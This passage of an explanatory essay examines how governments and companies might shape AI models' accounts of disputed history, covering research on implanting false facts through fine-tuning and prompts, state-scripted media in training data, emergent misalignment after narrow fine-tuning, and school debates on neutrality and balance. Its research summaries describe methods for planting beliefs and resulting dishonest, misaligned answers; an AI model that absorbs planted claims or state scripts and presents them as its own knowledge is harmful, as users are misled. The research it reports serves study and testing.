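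Invented conversations worked as well as documents when training included both the user's words and the reply. Training on the reply alone, the standard practice and the one in the formula above, had a weaker effect. A ministry that supplied articles could therefore change a model more deeply than one that supplied questions and answers making the same claim.

The experiments covered isolated facts and didn't test interpretations or values, but they still bear on disputed history. A wrong claim about who first printed a book with movable type is more like the claim about the golfer than the one about gravity, because it conflicts with little else the model has learned. Once the model has learned such a claim, asking whether it is sure won't reveal the error, and a probe may miss it. Someone has to judge the claim before training, while the document that makes it and the supplier's name are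 still available.

A newer method does not need a separate training run for each fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact stated before it in a marked field of the prompt. They then put a new false fact in the field and asked the model about it. The share of answers that used the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source rose from 9 per cent for the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

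Anyone who controls such a model's prompt can change what it treats as true by typing a sentence. But the method works only on a model prepared for it, and the evidence is limited because the main tests used a small model and took their new facts from the same generator as the training facts. The models also gave in to a user's objections more often than models trained on documents about a single fact did. Sutradhar and Roger, who wanted better ways to test AI systems for safety, regard the method as a research tool, not as something for products.

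### State media in the training data

A government's account can reach a model without anyone writing fine-tuning records, because pretraining collections already contain a great deal of official text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) traced this in six studies, five of them about China.

Waight and colleagues first looked for official wording in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. They compared its 189 million Chinese documents with about 530,000 newspaper articles that they had traced to government scripts, and about 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, had long overlaps in wording with these articles, some 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political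 leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Most of the matches shared only passages with the official articles. Just 12 per cent came from a known government or news site, so blocking official websites would miss most of the copied wording.

Companies don't publish the training data for their commercial models, so in the second study Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it. They took 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the official articles, gave models the first ten words and checked whether they completed the rest almost exactly. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so for between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This makes it likely that the models were trained on the official text, but doesn't show that it affected the opinions in their answers.

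Only the third study changed what a model was trained on. Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 13b, a small model with little Chinese in its original training data, additional pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents. One set held newspaper articles scripted by the state. Another held unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched by topic, year and length, and the last held ordinary web pages. All versions then received the same English training in answering questions. GPT-4o judged whether each version's answers to 144 questions about China were more favourable to the Chinese government than the answers of the version without the extra Chinese text.

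After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new answer was the more favourable one almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but less so. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it said China is a democratic country.

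This is good evidence that scripted text can shift a model's answers, and the comparison with other press articles makes it unlikely that the subject matter alone was responsible. It is weaker evidence about commercial products, because the model was small and already old at the time, and the articles were added near the end of its training, when new text tends to have more influence. Waight and colleagues got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B, which is newer but also small. The effect shrank when they ran the later question-answering training in Chinese instead of English, so a developer's other choices can reduce it.

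In the fourth study, nine research assistants read pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, one to a question in Chinese and one to the same question in English. Both answers were shown in the same language, so the assistants couldn't tell which was which. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 52.8 per cent for questions about other countries. When GPT-4o judged its own answers, the figure was 84 per cent. The fifth study found the same pattern in questions about Xi or the Communist Party that real people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

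These comparisons show that the language of a question changes the answer, but they don't show why. People who write in Chinese may describe China more favorably for reasons unrelated to state scripts.

The sixth study is correlational. It covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its main language. The less free a country's press, the more often models favoured its government when asked in its main language instead of English. Replacing English with Chinese or Spanish as the comparison language generally gave similar results. However, countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, including how much text exists in their languages. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study is conclusive, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six together.

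All the commercial models in the article are now out of date, so Waight and colleagues run a website that repeats several of the studies on newer ones. The main patterns remain. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, which the researchers wrote for Good Authority, reports that in a test of GPT-5.5 covering 38 countries, answers still favoured those in power more where the press was less free. Newer models also complete the official phrases much more often than the older ones did.

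The researchers say they have no evidence that governments have tried to influence models this way. China wrote its scripts for newspaper readers. But a government that wants to influence models can now read how little text it took to change a small model.

### Effects on other subjects

A model that has just learned a correction may also bring it up where it doesn't belong. One of Slocum and colleagues' false facts concerned Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When a user asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, the trained model mentioned Relyvrio. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced such intrusions, as did putting a marker at the start of each training document, but some remained. A model trained heavily on Dokdo might similarly bring up the islets when someone asks about squid fishing.

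Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts in the Harry Potter books. The models' scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so a developer who ran only those tests would not have noticed the damage.

Some side effects are much broader. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to harmful or dishonest answers on unrelated subjects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers to general questions from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

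Harmless training examples can have such an effect too. In a 2025 experiment, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model on archaic bird names that were accurate for their time. The model then answered some unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and named the telegraph as a recent invention. Schoolbooks and ministry statements also have a recognisable style and outlook, and a model trained on them could pick those up along with the facts.

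It is hard to predict when this will happen. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage was broad but uneven across questions. The model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions the damage would affect, which suggests that a developer may one day be able to check for it in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the cause remains in dispute, and that the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. A figure such as 40.7 per cent is therefore a poor guide to the effect of another dataset.

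In Waight and colleagues' training experiment with political text, scripted articles about China had much less effect on answers about other countries than on answers about China. They also affected answers about China in other languages, most of all in Japanese and in traditional Chinese characters, which share many tokens with the simplified characters of the articles. The researchers didn't test for dishonesty or other general misbehaviour. There is little direct evidence on whether training on a few thousand records about one country's history would cause such misbehaviour, though accurate records are probably less risky than deliberately bad advice.

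### A private correction of DeepSeek

Companies correct models on political subjects as well. In early 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776, a retrained version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The number is the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Perplexity had listed subjects it considered censored in China, collected questions about them and trained the model to answer fully.

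R1 had a bias to correct, although researchers disagree about where it was. Waight and colleagues found R1's answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99 per cent of their questions. But *Relative Bias* (2025) tested several models on 100 sensitive questions about China and found a bias only in the version of R1 on DeepSeek's website. A copy of R1 hosted by Amazon answered much like the other models. If that result held generally, the website would be the main problem, and anyone could avoid it by running the model elsewhere.

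*R1dacted* (2025) suggests that at least part of the problem lay in the models themselves. The researchers collected 10,030 prompts likely to trigger censorship in R1 and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. In 12.92 per cent of cases, V3 gave stock, pro-China replies that did not answer the question, and in 0.48 per cent it refused outright. R1's rate was much higher. The choice of questions probably explains some of the disagreement, since prompts picked because they provoke censorship will turn up more of it than general questions about China.

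Perplexity's retraining didn't carry over fully to Chinese. TechCrunch reported that a developer who tested R1 1776 soon after its release found that it still refused many requests in Chinese. The original censorship was meant for the people most likely to ask in that language. A company or ministry that checks its correction only in English would miss these refusals, which is a good reason to test in several languages, as Estonia's institute does.

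Someone also had to decide what R1 1776's new answers should be. Removing a refusal to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 restores a settled fact. But Taiwan's legal status is contested, and a model that stops repeating Beijing's position needs a different answer. Perplexity, a private company, chose the subjects and approved the answers, and neither Chinese nor American voters had any say. Its advantage over a ministry is that it published the model openly, so outsiders could test it and find that the correction was incomplete.

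### Supplying a source with the question

Instead of training a model on a correction, a developer can give it a document containing the correction when a user asks a question. This is nearly as effective at getting the model to use the fact. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, models that had a false fact in their instructions applied it in practical tasks and estimates about as readily as models trained on it. When someone objected, the instructed models often dropped the fact, while the trained models usually kept it.

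A persistent correction is useful when the claim is settled. If a chatbot keeps naming King Sejo instead of King Sejong as the creator of the Korean alphabet, a correction that holds when a stubborn user argues against it is an improvement. It also works where a school runs the model without a search tool. For a contested claim, it is better if the model can change its answer when a user raises a good objection.

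A supplied document also makes attribution easier. When Sutradhar and Roger put a false fact in an ordinary model's prompt and the model went along with it, the model almost always said where the fact had come from. They had to train it specifically to stop. A model fine-tuned on a ministry's text has no such source to name when it answers a question, so it presents the ministry's claim as its own knowledge.

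A model given documents can repeat their claims as fact, as Naver's summary did with Dokdo. Documents that mostly take no side can still change a model's answer, as happened with the Spratly Islands. If a search returns only one government's pages, the user gets only that government's account, even if the summary names the source.

When a model answers from supplied documents, errors are easier to find and fix, because the user can open the cited page and the company can add a missing one without retraining the model. For a contested claim, supplying documents from both sides is therefore usually better than fine-tuning the model on an answer. Fine-tuning can still help if the training records teach the model to say whose claim it is repeating, while the documents supply the claim itself.

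## Deciding whether a claim is open, and how to word the answer

A developer deciding how a model should answer questions about the Liancourt Rocks can, like a history teacher, either state a conclusion as true or set out the competing views and let the audience decide. Philosophers of education call these approaches directive and non-directive teaching, and have argued for more than forty years about when each is right.

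### Three tests for an open question

The simplest test is the behavioural criterion, under which a teacher treats a question as open whenever a fair number of people dispute the answer. It is attractive because nobody has to judge who is right. A company with customers in both Seoul and Tokyo could note that the two governments disagree and stay out of the argument.

In 1981 the philosopher of education Robert Dearden rejected the behavioural criterion, under which a question is controversial if people disagree about it. He pointed out that children argue about capital cities even though the answers are well established. If any counter-assertion is enough to open a question, however baseless or self-interested, then even the shape of the Earth is controversial, as Anders and Shudak (2016) recount in *Criteria for Controversy*. Governments make this problem worse because a foreign ministry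 can quickly publish a denial of a fact it dislikes, and the criterion would then treat that fact as one side of a dispute.

Under the political criterion, which is meant for moral questions, a teacher presents an answer as right if the public values of a liberal democracy imply it, and otherwise leaves the question open. Slavery contradicts equal citizenship, one of these values, so the teacher says it is wrong. Those values don't settle whether eating meat is wrong, so the teacher leaves that to the pupils. The argument for this rule is that a state school uses the state's power over families who can't easily leave, so it should promote only the values that the state may impose on everyone.

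Michael Hand, the best-known participant in this debate, replies that the line between public and private values limits what the state may force people to do, whereas a teacher gives information and advice. Public values also change. Anders and Shudak give the example of divorce, which the public once condemned, then argued over and now largely accepts. Within a few generations, teachers who followed the political criterion would have taught first one answer and then its opposite as settled.

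Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, who studied 35 teachers and 1,001 students in American high schools, treat a policy question as open if it is on ballots, before courts or in party programmes. They don't apply this test to facts. Climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, so a school would be wrong to present that as debatable just because politicians dispute it, as Newman (2017) reports in *Review of The Political Classroom*. How a country should respond is still an open question.

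Hand defends a third test, which he calls the epistemic criterion. Using Dearden's words, he would teach an issue as controversial only if "contrary views can be held without those views being contrary to reason". He argues that schools exist to make pupils rational. If a teacher treats a proven claim as open because some people reject it, pupils may learn to base their beliefs on agreement instead of evidence. And if a teacher gets pupils to believe something the evidence does not establish, Hand thinks something other than evidence must have persuaded them, which he regards as indoctrination.

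Both parts of the argument have critics. Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith reply that when a teacher withholds the solution to a maths problem, pupils don't conclude there isn't one. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, agrees and adds that a person can have good grounds for a belief that someone else may reasonably reject. A teacher could pass on such a belief by giving those grounds, without indoctrinating anyone. Hand surveyed the objections again in *Revisited* (2025) and still defends his criterion.

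Tillson defends it too, but for a different reason and only for what he calls momentous propositions, where being wrong has serious consequences. If a doctor knew that smoking causes cancer but told only the patients who asked, we would think the doctor had done something wrong. Teachers have a similar duty to make sure pupils leave with the right answer.

The reply about the maths problem is also weaker when applied to a chatbot. The pupils know that their teacher has the answer and will probably give it eventually. Someone who asks a chatbot whether vaccines cause autism, and gets a case for each side, has no later lesson in which to learn the answer and may reasonably conclude that doctors are divided. For factual questions, the epistemic criterion is therefore the best of the three tests. In *Of Conspiracy and Controversy*, Bezalel reaches a similar view about conspiracy theories. He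 finds that the behavioural and political criteria fail and that the epistemic one is necessary, though he thinks teachers must also help pupils develop good intellectual habits.

Hand's criterion does not specify who judges what is contrary to reason. Anders and Shudak would ask whether the relevant experts actually disagree and whether the question matters in pupils' lives. Tillson also relies on agreement among experts, because no teacher can check the evidence in every field, a limit that AI companies share.

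Anders and Shudak accept that every expert has some perspective, which raises the question of which experts to trust. They suggest checking for assumptions that an expert adopts only to reach a desired conclusion and that don't fit with the expert's other views. The same check works on governments. South Korea says that no dispute exists over Dokdo, which it holds and Japan claims. Japan says the same about the Senkaku Islands, which it holds and China claims. Governments evidently deny that a dispute exists when they already hold the islands, so a model should not repeat the denial as a finding.

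### The tests applied to three cases

The political criterion is little help with questions of fact, because nobody can establish what happened in 1940 by appealing to values. The other two criteria give different answers in two of the three cases below.

| Question | Do people disagree? | Do liberal public values settle it? | Do reason and evidence settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the Holocaust happen? | Yes, some people deny it | They condemn the crime but can't prove the event | Yes, it happened |
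| Did the Baltic states join the Soviet Union freely in 1940? | Yes, Russia's leaders say they consented | They condemn the coercion but can't prove it | Yes, the Soviet Union forced them |
| Whose territory are the Liancourt Rocks? | Yes, two governments claim them | No | No |

The perpetrators' own records, survivors' testimony and physical remains all show that Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews. Under the behavioural criterion, a few deniers would be enough to make the question count as open. Tillson thinks a teacher should not ask whether the Holocaust happened if the pupils already know it did, because asking suggests doubt. If some pupils have heard denials, the teacher should raise the subject to correct them. A chatbot usually can't tell whether a user has heard denials, but someone who asks whether the Holocaust happened has already raised the question, and needs a plain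 yes and some of the evidence.

Historians disagree about related questions, such as when the Nazi leadership decided to kill all of Europe's Jews. A developer therefore has to apply the test to each claim separately. If the developer treats the whole topic as settled, the model may leave out a real debate, but treating it all as contested may lead the model to cast doubt on the murders.

In the Baltic case, the evidence contradicts a powerful government's account. In June 1940 the Soviet Union sent ultimatums to Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania and moved in troops. Only one list of candidates was permitted in each country's July elections, and the new parliaments asked to join the Soviet Union. In 2020 President Vladimir Putin wrote that the three countries had joined on a contractual basis, with the consent of their elected authorities. The parliaments did vote to join, but their vote is weak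 evidence of consent because Soviet troops were already there and the elections had allowed no opposition. Lawyers still discuss how the law of occupation applied to the decades that followed. A model can report that discussion and Putin's claim while saying plainly that the annexation was forced.

Under the epistemic test, the only open question about the Liancourt Rocks is who has sovereignty over them. Japan incorporated the islets into Shimane Prefecture in 1905, when it was tightening its control over Korea, and Japan and South Korea disagree about whether Korea already owned them. The peace treaty Japan signed in San Francisco in 1951 doesn't mention them. A court would have to decide how much each of these facts counts.

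Experts often side with their own country here, which makes their disagreement weaker evidence that the question is open. But some have disagreed with their own government. The Japanese historian Naitō Seichū, for example, rejected much of Japan's historical case. This suggests that the case has real weaknesses, but it doesn't settle the legal question.

If a developer replaced "liberal public values" in the political criterion with the values a particular state proclaims, the islets would count as settled Korean territory in Seoul and settled Japanese territory in Tokyo. Governments that send corrections often apply this version of the criterion.

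### Neutrality

Once a developer has decided that a claim is open, it still has to word the answer. A neutral answer takes no side on the contested part of the question. Wikipedia probably has the best-known rules for this. Its editors must fairly represent the significant views that reliable sources have published, and must not state seriously contested claims as facts, or facts as opinions. Under the rule of due weight, each view gets space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, regardless of its popularity with the public. A view with very few supporters may get no space, which is why the article on the Earth does not treat a flat Earth as a possibility.

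OpenAI similarly tells its models to take an objective point of view by default. Where there is no valid opposing perspective, it wants a straightforward answer without "false neutrality". It also tells models not to avoid a topic just because it is sensitive, because a refusal "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". Its sample answer about Tiananmen Square describes the protests and massacre of 1989 and adds that China still censors discussion of them. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says the company asks its models to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones.

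Both companies' rules resemble the epistemic criterion. In practice, their staff and the models they train decide whether an opposing view is valid or whether a consensus exists.

The best argument for neutrality is that OpenAI and Anthropic have users on both sides of almost every border dispute, and none of those users chose them to settle it. Anthropic argues that a model fails to respect the user's independence if it makes a more persuasive case for one side than the other. A neutral answer also stays acceptable when the user crosses a border or asks in another language.

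Complete neutrality is impossible, as Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. Every answer has effects, and people disagree about the baseline for measuring them. Calling the islets disputed helps Japan, for example, while declining to discuss them suits South Korea. Fisher and colleagues recommend approximating neutrality, such as by presenting several reasonable views or disclosing a system's leanings. They also consider neutrality across a range of systems, where users can choose among models with different outlooks.

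Names cause the same difficulty on a smaller scale. English Wikipedia calls its article "Liancourt Rocks", after a French whaling ship, which avoids both national names but is unfamiliar to most people who live nearby. The rule of due weight can also reproduce bias in the sources. If a state controls the press and universities, most of the sources in its language may support the official account, and an editor or model that follows them in proportion will support it too.

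Developers have begun to measure neutrality, mainly on American politics. The US government now requires "ideological neutrality" of models it buys. Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposing sides. A hypothetical pair about the islets could ask for one essay arguing that they are Korean and another arguing that they are Japanese. A model counts as even-handed if the two essays are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Anthropic ran 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the answers.

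In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, xAI's Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. These models are now old, and Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their standing instructions while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic also graded its own products, although GPT-5's individual judgements matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's 92 per cent of the time in a smaller sample. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85 per cent of the time.

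The graders sometimes disagreed about evasive answers. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. This is a disagreement about what neutrality means, and a different grader would have given Llama 4 a higher score.

Anthropic's test measures whether a model treats opposing sides equally. A model can score well by writing two equally good one-sided essays, although each user sees only one and may not be told that another side exists. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than the other models tested, but in only 46 per cent of its responses. Equal treatment is also wrong for settled claims, because a model that argued equally well that the Holocaust did and did not happen would count as even-handed. Anthropic acknowledges that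 there is no agreed definition of political bias, and it did not test international politics.

OpenAI tested its own models for political bias and found less in GPT-5 than in any earlier one, as Axios reports in *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). The test imitates real conversations with ChatGPT but excludes behaviour tied to web search, according to OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. A test with that limit could not have caught Naver's mistake about Dokdo, which came from a page the search had found.

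### Balance

A balanced answer sets out the competing accounts, whereas a neutral one may leave them out. German schools have a well-known standard for balance. In 1976, after years of argument about civics teaching, Baden-Württemberg's agency for political education invited educators from the left and right to the town of Beutelsbach. Hans-Georg Wehling, who took part, wrote down three principles he thought they shared. Teachers must not overwhelm pupils with a desired opinion. Whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics must also appear controversial in class. Pupils should learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests in it. The participants never voted on the text, but teachers across Germany came to accept it as the Beutelsbach Consensus.

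The second Beutelsbach principle combines two tests, whether scholars disagree and whether politicians disagree, and these can conflict. For example, scholars agree on the causes of climate change but politicians do not. Emily Robertson calls this an expert-public disagreement and distinguishes it from disagreement among experts, according to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog. The principle's wording doesn't specify what a teacher should do when only politicians disagree. It can also give political parties grounds for complaint. In 2018 the Hamburg branch of the far-right party AfD opened a website where people could report teachers who were not neutral enough. Ministries that invite reports about chatbots face a similar risk, because people who complain of imbalance may really object to the facts.

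An Israeli-Palestinian textbook shows how far balance can go. Dan Bar-On, an Israeli psychologist, and Sami Adwan, a Palestinian education researcher, helped found the Peace Research Institute in the Middle East (PRIME). From 2002 they worked with teachers from both sides on a history of the conflict. They wrote two accounts instead of trying to agree on one. Each page has an Israeli and a Palestinian narrative side by side, with blank space between them for pupils to write in. For 1948, the Israeli column describes the War of Independence and the Palestinian column describes the Nakba, Arabic for "catastrophe".

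Israelis wrote the book's Israeli column and Palestinians wrote the Palestinian one, so each side can recognise its own account. A single neutral text would have needed one name for the events of 1948, and would probably have satisfied neither side. Pupils also learn how differently their neighbours remember the same year, which a merged account can hide. But both education ministries rejected the book, and in 2010 the Israeli ministry stopped a high school near Gaza from using it.

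The format has weaknesses apart from the politics. Two national columns leave little space for Israelis or Palestinians who reject their own side's usual account. And if one column contains a factual mistake, the equal layout makes it look like a difference of perspective. A model that used this format would need to state what the evidence settles, such as dates and documented expulsions, before giving the two narratives.

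Equal space does the most damage when the evidence strongly favours one side, a problem journalists call false balance. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as Bias*, studied how leading American newspapers covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. Just over half of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to the warming and the view that natural variation alone explained it. Each article may have looked fair, but together they misled readers about the state of the science, because scientists were nowhere near evenly divided.

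Warnick and Smith propose what they call soft-directive teaching for schools. The teacher gives the most reasonable position and the reasons for it, then asks pupils to consider why it might be wrong. Tillson objects that this gives every claim the same degree of confidence, when pupils should be much surer that dinosaurs existed than that an asteroid killed them. His objection is fair if the teacher uses the same phrases every time, but a model can state how confident experts are about each claim. For a question of interpretation, such as Germany's share of the blame for the First World War, an answer that names the leading view and its main rivals will usually help more than a list of opinions that doesn't show how much support each has.

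*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar idea called Overton pluralism, in which a model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a society considers acceptable. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured it by asking more than a thousand Americans how well the answers of eight models represented their views. The models scored about 0.4 on average, where 1 would mean representing every viewpoint.

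The low scores show that models leave out many views people hold, but not that the models should have included them all, since a common view can still be contrary to the evidence. Like the behavioural criterion, these surveys count people, so a developer that used one as its target would first have to decide which views are reasonable. The score also depends on who takes the survey, and an American sample would probably include very few people with strong feelings about the Liancourt Rocks.

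There is some evidence from schools that hearing several views is good for people. Hess and McAvoy found that students in classes with frequent, lively discussion of controversial issues became more interested in politics and more willing to listen to opponents than those in lecture-based classes. But the students were arguing with one another, so someone who reads a balanced paragraph alone may not gain as much.

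### The official narrative

A government that wants a model to give its account can claim democratic authority because voters elected it, not OpenAI. Supporters of the political criterion make the related argument that public institutions should promote the principles a democracy depends on.

This argument confuses two kinds of authority, which Anders and Shudak distinguish in their discussion of teachers. A political authority can require people to comply, whereas an expert can only give them good reason to believe something. South Korea's government can require its officials to write "Dokdo" on every map, but that order is not evidence about who owned the islets in 1905. If the foreign ministry also publishes an old map, historians can examine it, and it would count just as much if a private collector had found it.

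Governments also change their official accounts without new evidence. For decades the Soviet government denied that its 1939 pact with Nazi Germany had included secret protocols dividing eastern Europe. In December 1989 the Soviet parliament acknowledged the protocols and declared them invalid. By 2020 Putin was defending the Baltic annexations as lawful. A model fine-tuned on Moscow's corrections in 1988, 1990 and 2020 would have given three different accounts of the same events.

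A more modest version of the democratic argument limits what the state may teach. Some liberal philosophers think public schools should teach as true only what all politically reasonable citizens could accept. That would stop a government from imposing a contested view on a minority, but it could also keep well-supported facts out of schools because some citizens reject them. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding the Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, argues that this position either leads to absurd results or, if revised to avoid them, undermines itself. He would instead have schools teach what the evidence establishes and what matters most to pupils. A government could then choose which subjects a school assistant covers in depth, but not which claims it presents as fact.

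An official narrative is appropriate when a user asks for it. "What is Japan's position on Takeshima?" has a settled answer, and Japan's foreign ministry is the best source for it. Attributing the position to Japan lets the answer report the claim without endorsing it. Tillson makes a similar point about religion lessons, where a teacher can introduce a doctrine with "Catholics, like me, believe that" instead of stating it as fact.

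AI developers' neutrality rules don't prevent a government from running a chatbot that leaves out the attribution. OpenAI lets businesses and agencies that build on its models change the default point of view. In one of its examples, a customer instructs the model to oppose affirmative action, and the model's reply to a user describes the policy as discrimination. OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. Anthropic's even-handedness standards also don't bind customers who build on Claude, though those customers have to follow Anthropic's usage policy. A ministry could therefore build a history assistant that gives only the ministry's account, unless the AI developer considered this deceptive enough to break its usage rules.

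### How models handle revisionist accounts

Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, tested how often models drift towards revisionist accounts. They collected 500 events from 45 countries and regions, mostly from the twentieth century, and wrote two summaries of each. The factual summary was based on mainstream scholarship, and the revisionist one on distortions that governments or ideological movements had promoted. One example is the 1957 explosion of a nuclear waste tank in the Urals, which Soviet officials hid or described as a small industrial accident.

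A language model turned each event into 11 kinds of request, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post. Five small or medium-sized models answered all 5,500 requests. Three other models then judged by majority vote whether each answer was closer to the factual summary.

| Model | Non-factual answers to neutral requests | Non-factual answers to requests for the revisionist account |
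|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

Few of the non-factual answers to neutral requests endorsed the revisionist account outright, from 0.8 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini to 4.2 per cent for Mistral-7B. More often the models left out or softened the worst facts, for instance by calling a state-made famine "agricultural difficulties". GPT-4.1-mini omitted or softened facts in 54.5 per cent of its non-factual answers. Grok-3-mini's most common fault was false balance, at 44.7 per cent. The models had the most trouble with social media posts, museum labels, debates and commemorative speeches, and the least with fact checks and textbook chapters.

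Users can notice an outright denial and look it up, but they are less likely to notice a missing fact. Developers that check only for false statements would therefore miss omissions, the most common problem. The results also suggest that accuracy depends on the form of the request, so a model that describes an atrocity accurately in a textbook chapter may soften it in an 80-word museum label.

Much of what Ortu and colleagues count as a failure on the revisionist requests is a model doing what its developer wants, so the figures are less alarming than they look. Those requests were, for example, to write from a patriotic perspective or to defend a country against false accusations. Under OpenAI's rules, models should generally write arguments for any side when a user asks. OpenAI's example is an argument that Stalin was a good leader, in which the model also mentions the millions of deaths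 he caused. An answer without such a reminder could still mislead anyone who later reads it without the request.

The neutral results have limits too. No professional historians helped to write the summaries or judge the answers, and some of the pairs don't oppose fact to falsehood. In an entry about Japanese textbooks, the factual version is that schoolbooks have played down wartime atrocities, and the other is that revising the books is essential for patriotic education, which is partly a disagreement about what schools are for. The judges also differed, with one marking 8.3 per cent of GPT-4.1-mini's answers as non-factual and another marking 28.2 per cent. When five people rated 30 answers, the judges' majority verdict matched theirs 86.2 per cent of the time, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

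Estonia had one of the worst results of any country, with 49 per cent of answers non-factual, but the dataset has only three Estonian events. Guinea's rate of 38 per cent is more reliable because it comes from 50 events. Germany and Russia, whose twentieth-century crimes are much better documented in English, had rates of about 11 and 12 per cent. Ortu and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely to repeat other accounts when good English sources are scarce, which would strengthen the case for governments to supply text. But many of the distortions about Guinea came from its own former government, so a government that supplies documents should not be the only one to check them.

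### Matching the wording to the claim

No single wording is right for all four kinds of correction. For a contested claim, it is safest to start by stating the facts that both sides accept and attributing the rest. A longer answer can add the competing arguments, in proportion to their support among people who have studied the evidence. Religious claims need the same attribution, much as state schools, under human-rights standards, should teach about religions without preaching one.

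| Kind of correction | Neutrality | Balance | Official narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain error: who created the Korean alphabet? | Name King Sejong. There is no contested part to stay out of. | Wrong here. Giving King Sejo equal space would invent a dispute. | Harmless if it is correct, but the royal annals are the reason to believe it. |
| Interpretation: how much was Germany to blame for the war in 1914? | Give the agreed events and say that historians disagree. This is safe but tells the user little. | Usually best. Explain the main views and how much support each has among historians. | Report it only as a government's view. |
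| Disputed legal status: whose territory are the Liancourt Rocks? | Best for a short answer. Say that South Korea administers them and that both countries claim them. | Best for a longer answer. Add each side's evidence and its weak points. | Right if the user asks for one government's position. Stated as fact, it hides the other claim. |
| Religious claim: what does "this is my body" mean? | Say what each church teaches, without ruling on which is true. | Useful for comparing traditions, if members of each would recognise the description. | A church can say what it teaches. A government has no special knowledge of what the words mean. |

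## Religious claims in schools and in models

People can use the sentence "Moses led the Israelites out of Egypt" to make a religious claim or a historical one. In a synagogue, it is part of a sacred story about what God did for a people. As history, it describes events more than three thousand years ago. Most scholars doubt that an exodus took place on the scale the Bible describes, though some think a smaller escape lies behind the story. "Jews retell the exodus at Passover" is a claim about a community, and anyone can check it by attending the meal. A training record that answers "Did Moses lead the Israelites out of Egypt?" with only yes or no leaves out these distinctions.

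Attributing the claim to believers solves only part of the problem, because believers disagree about who speaks for them. Each side in the dispute over Dokdo has a foreign ministry that can state its position, but Hinduism has no central authority, and Sunni Muslims follow several schools of law. The Catholic Church has a central authority, but many Catholics reject some of its teaching. State schools faced these problems long before developers of chatbots did, and their failures have led to court cases.

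### The European standard

The European Convention on Human Rights requires states to respect parents' religious and philosophical convictions in education. The European Court of Human Rights set the test for this in *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen v. Denmark* (1976). Denmark had made sex education compulsory in state schools in 1970 and spread it across other subjects, so parents had no separate class to withdraw their children from. Three Christian couples objected, and the court ruled against them by six votes to one. It held that a state may teach matters that touch on religion, but must do so in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner" and must not indoctrinate. The Danish lessons met this test because they gave children accurate information and didn't promote any particular sexual behaviour.

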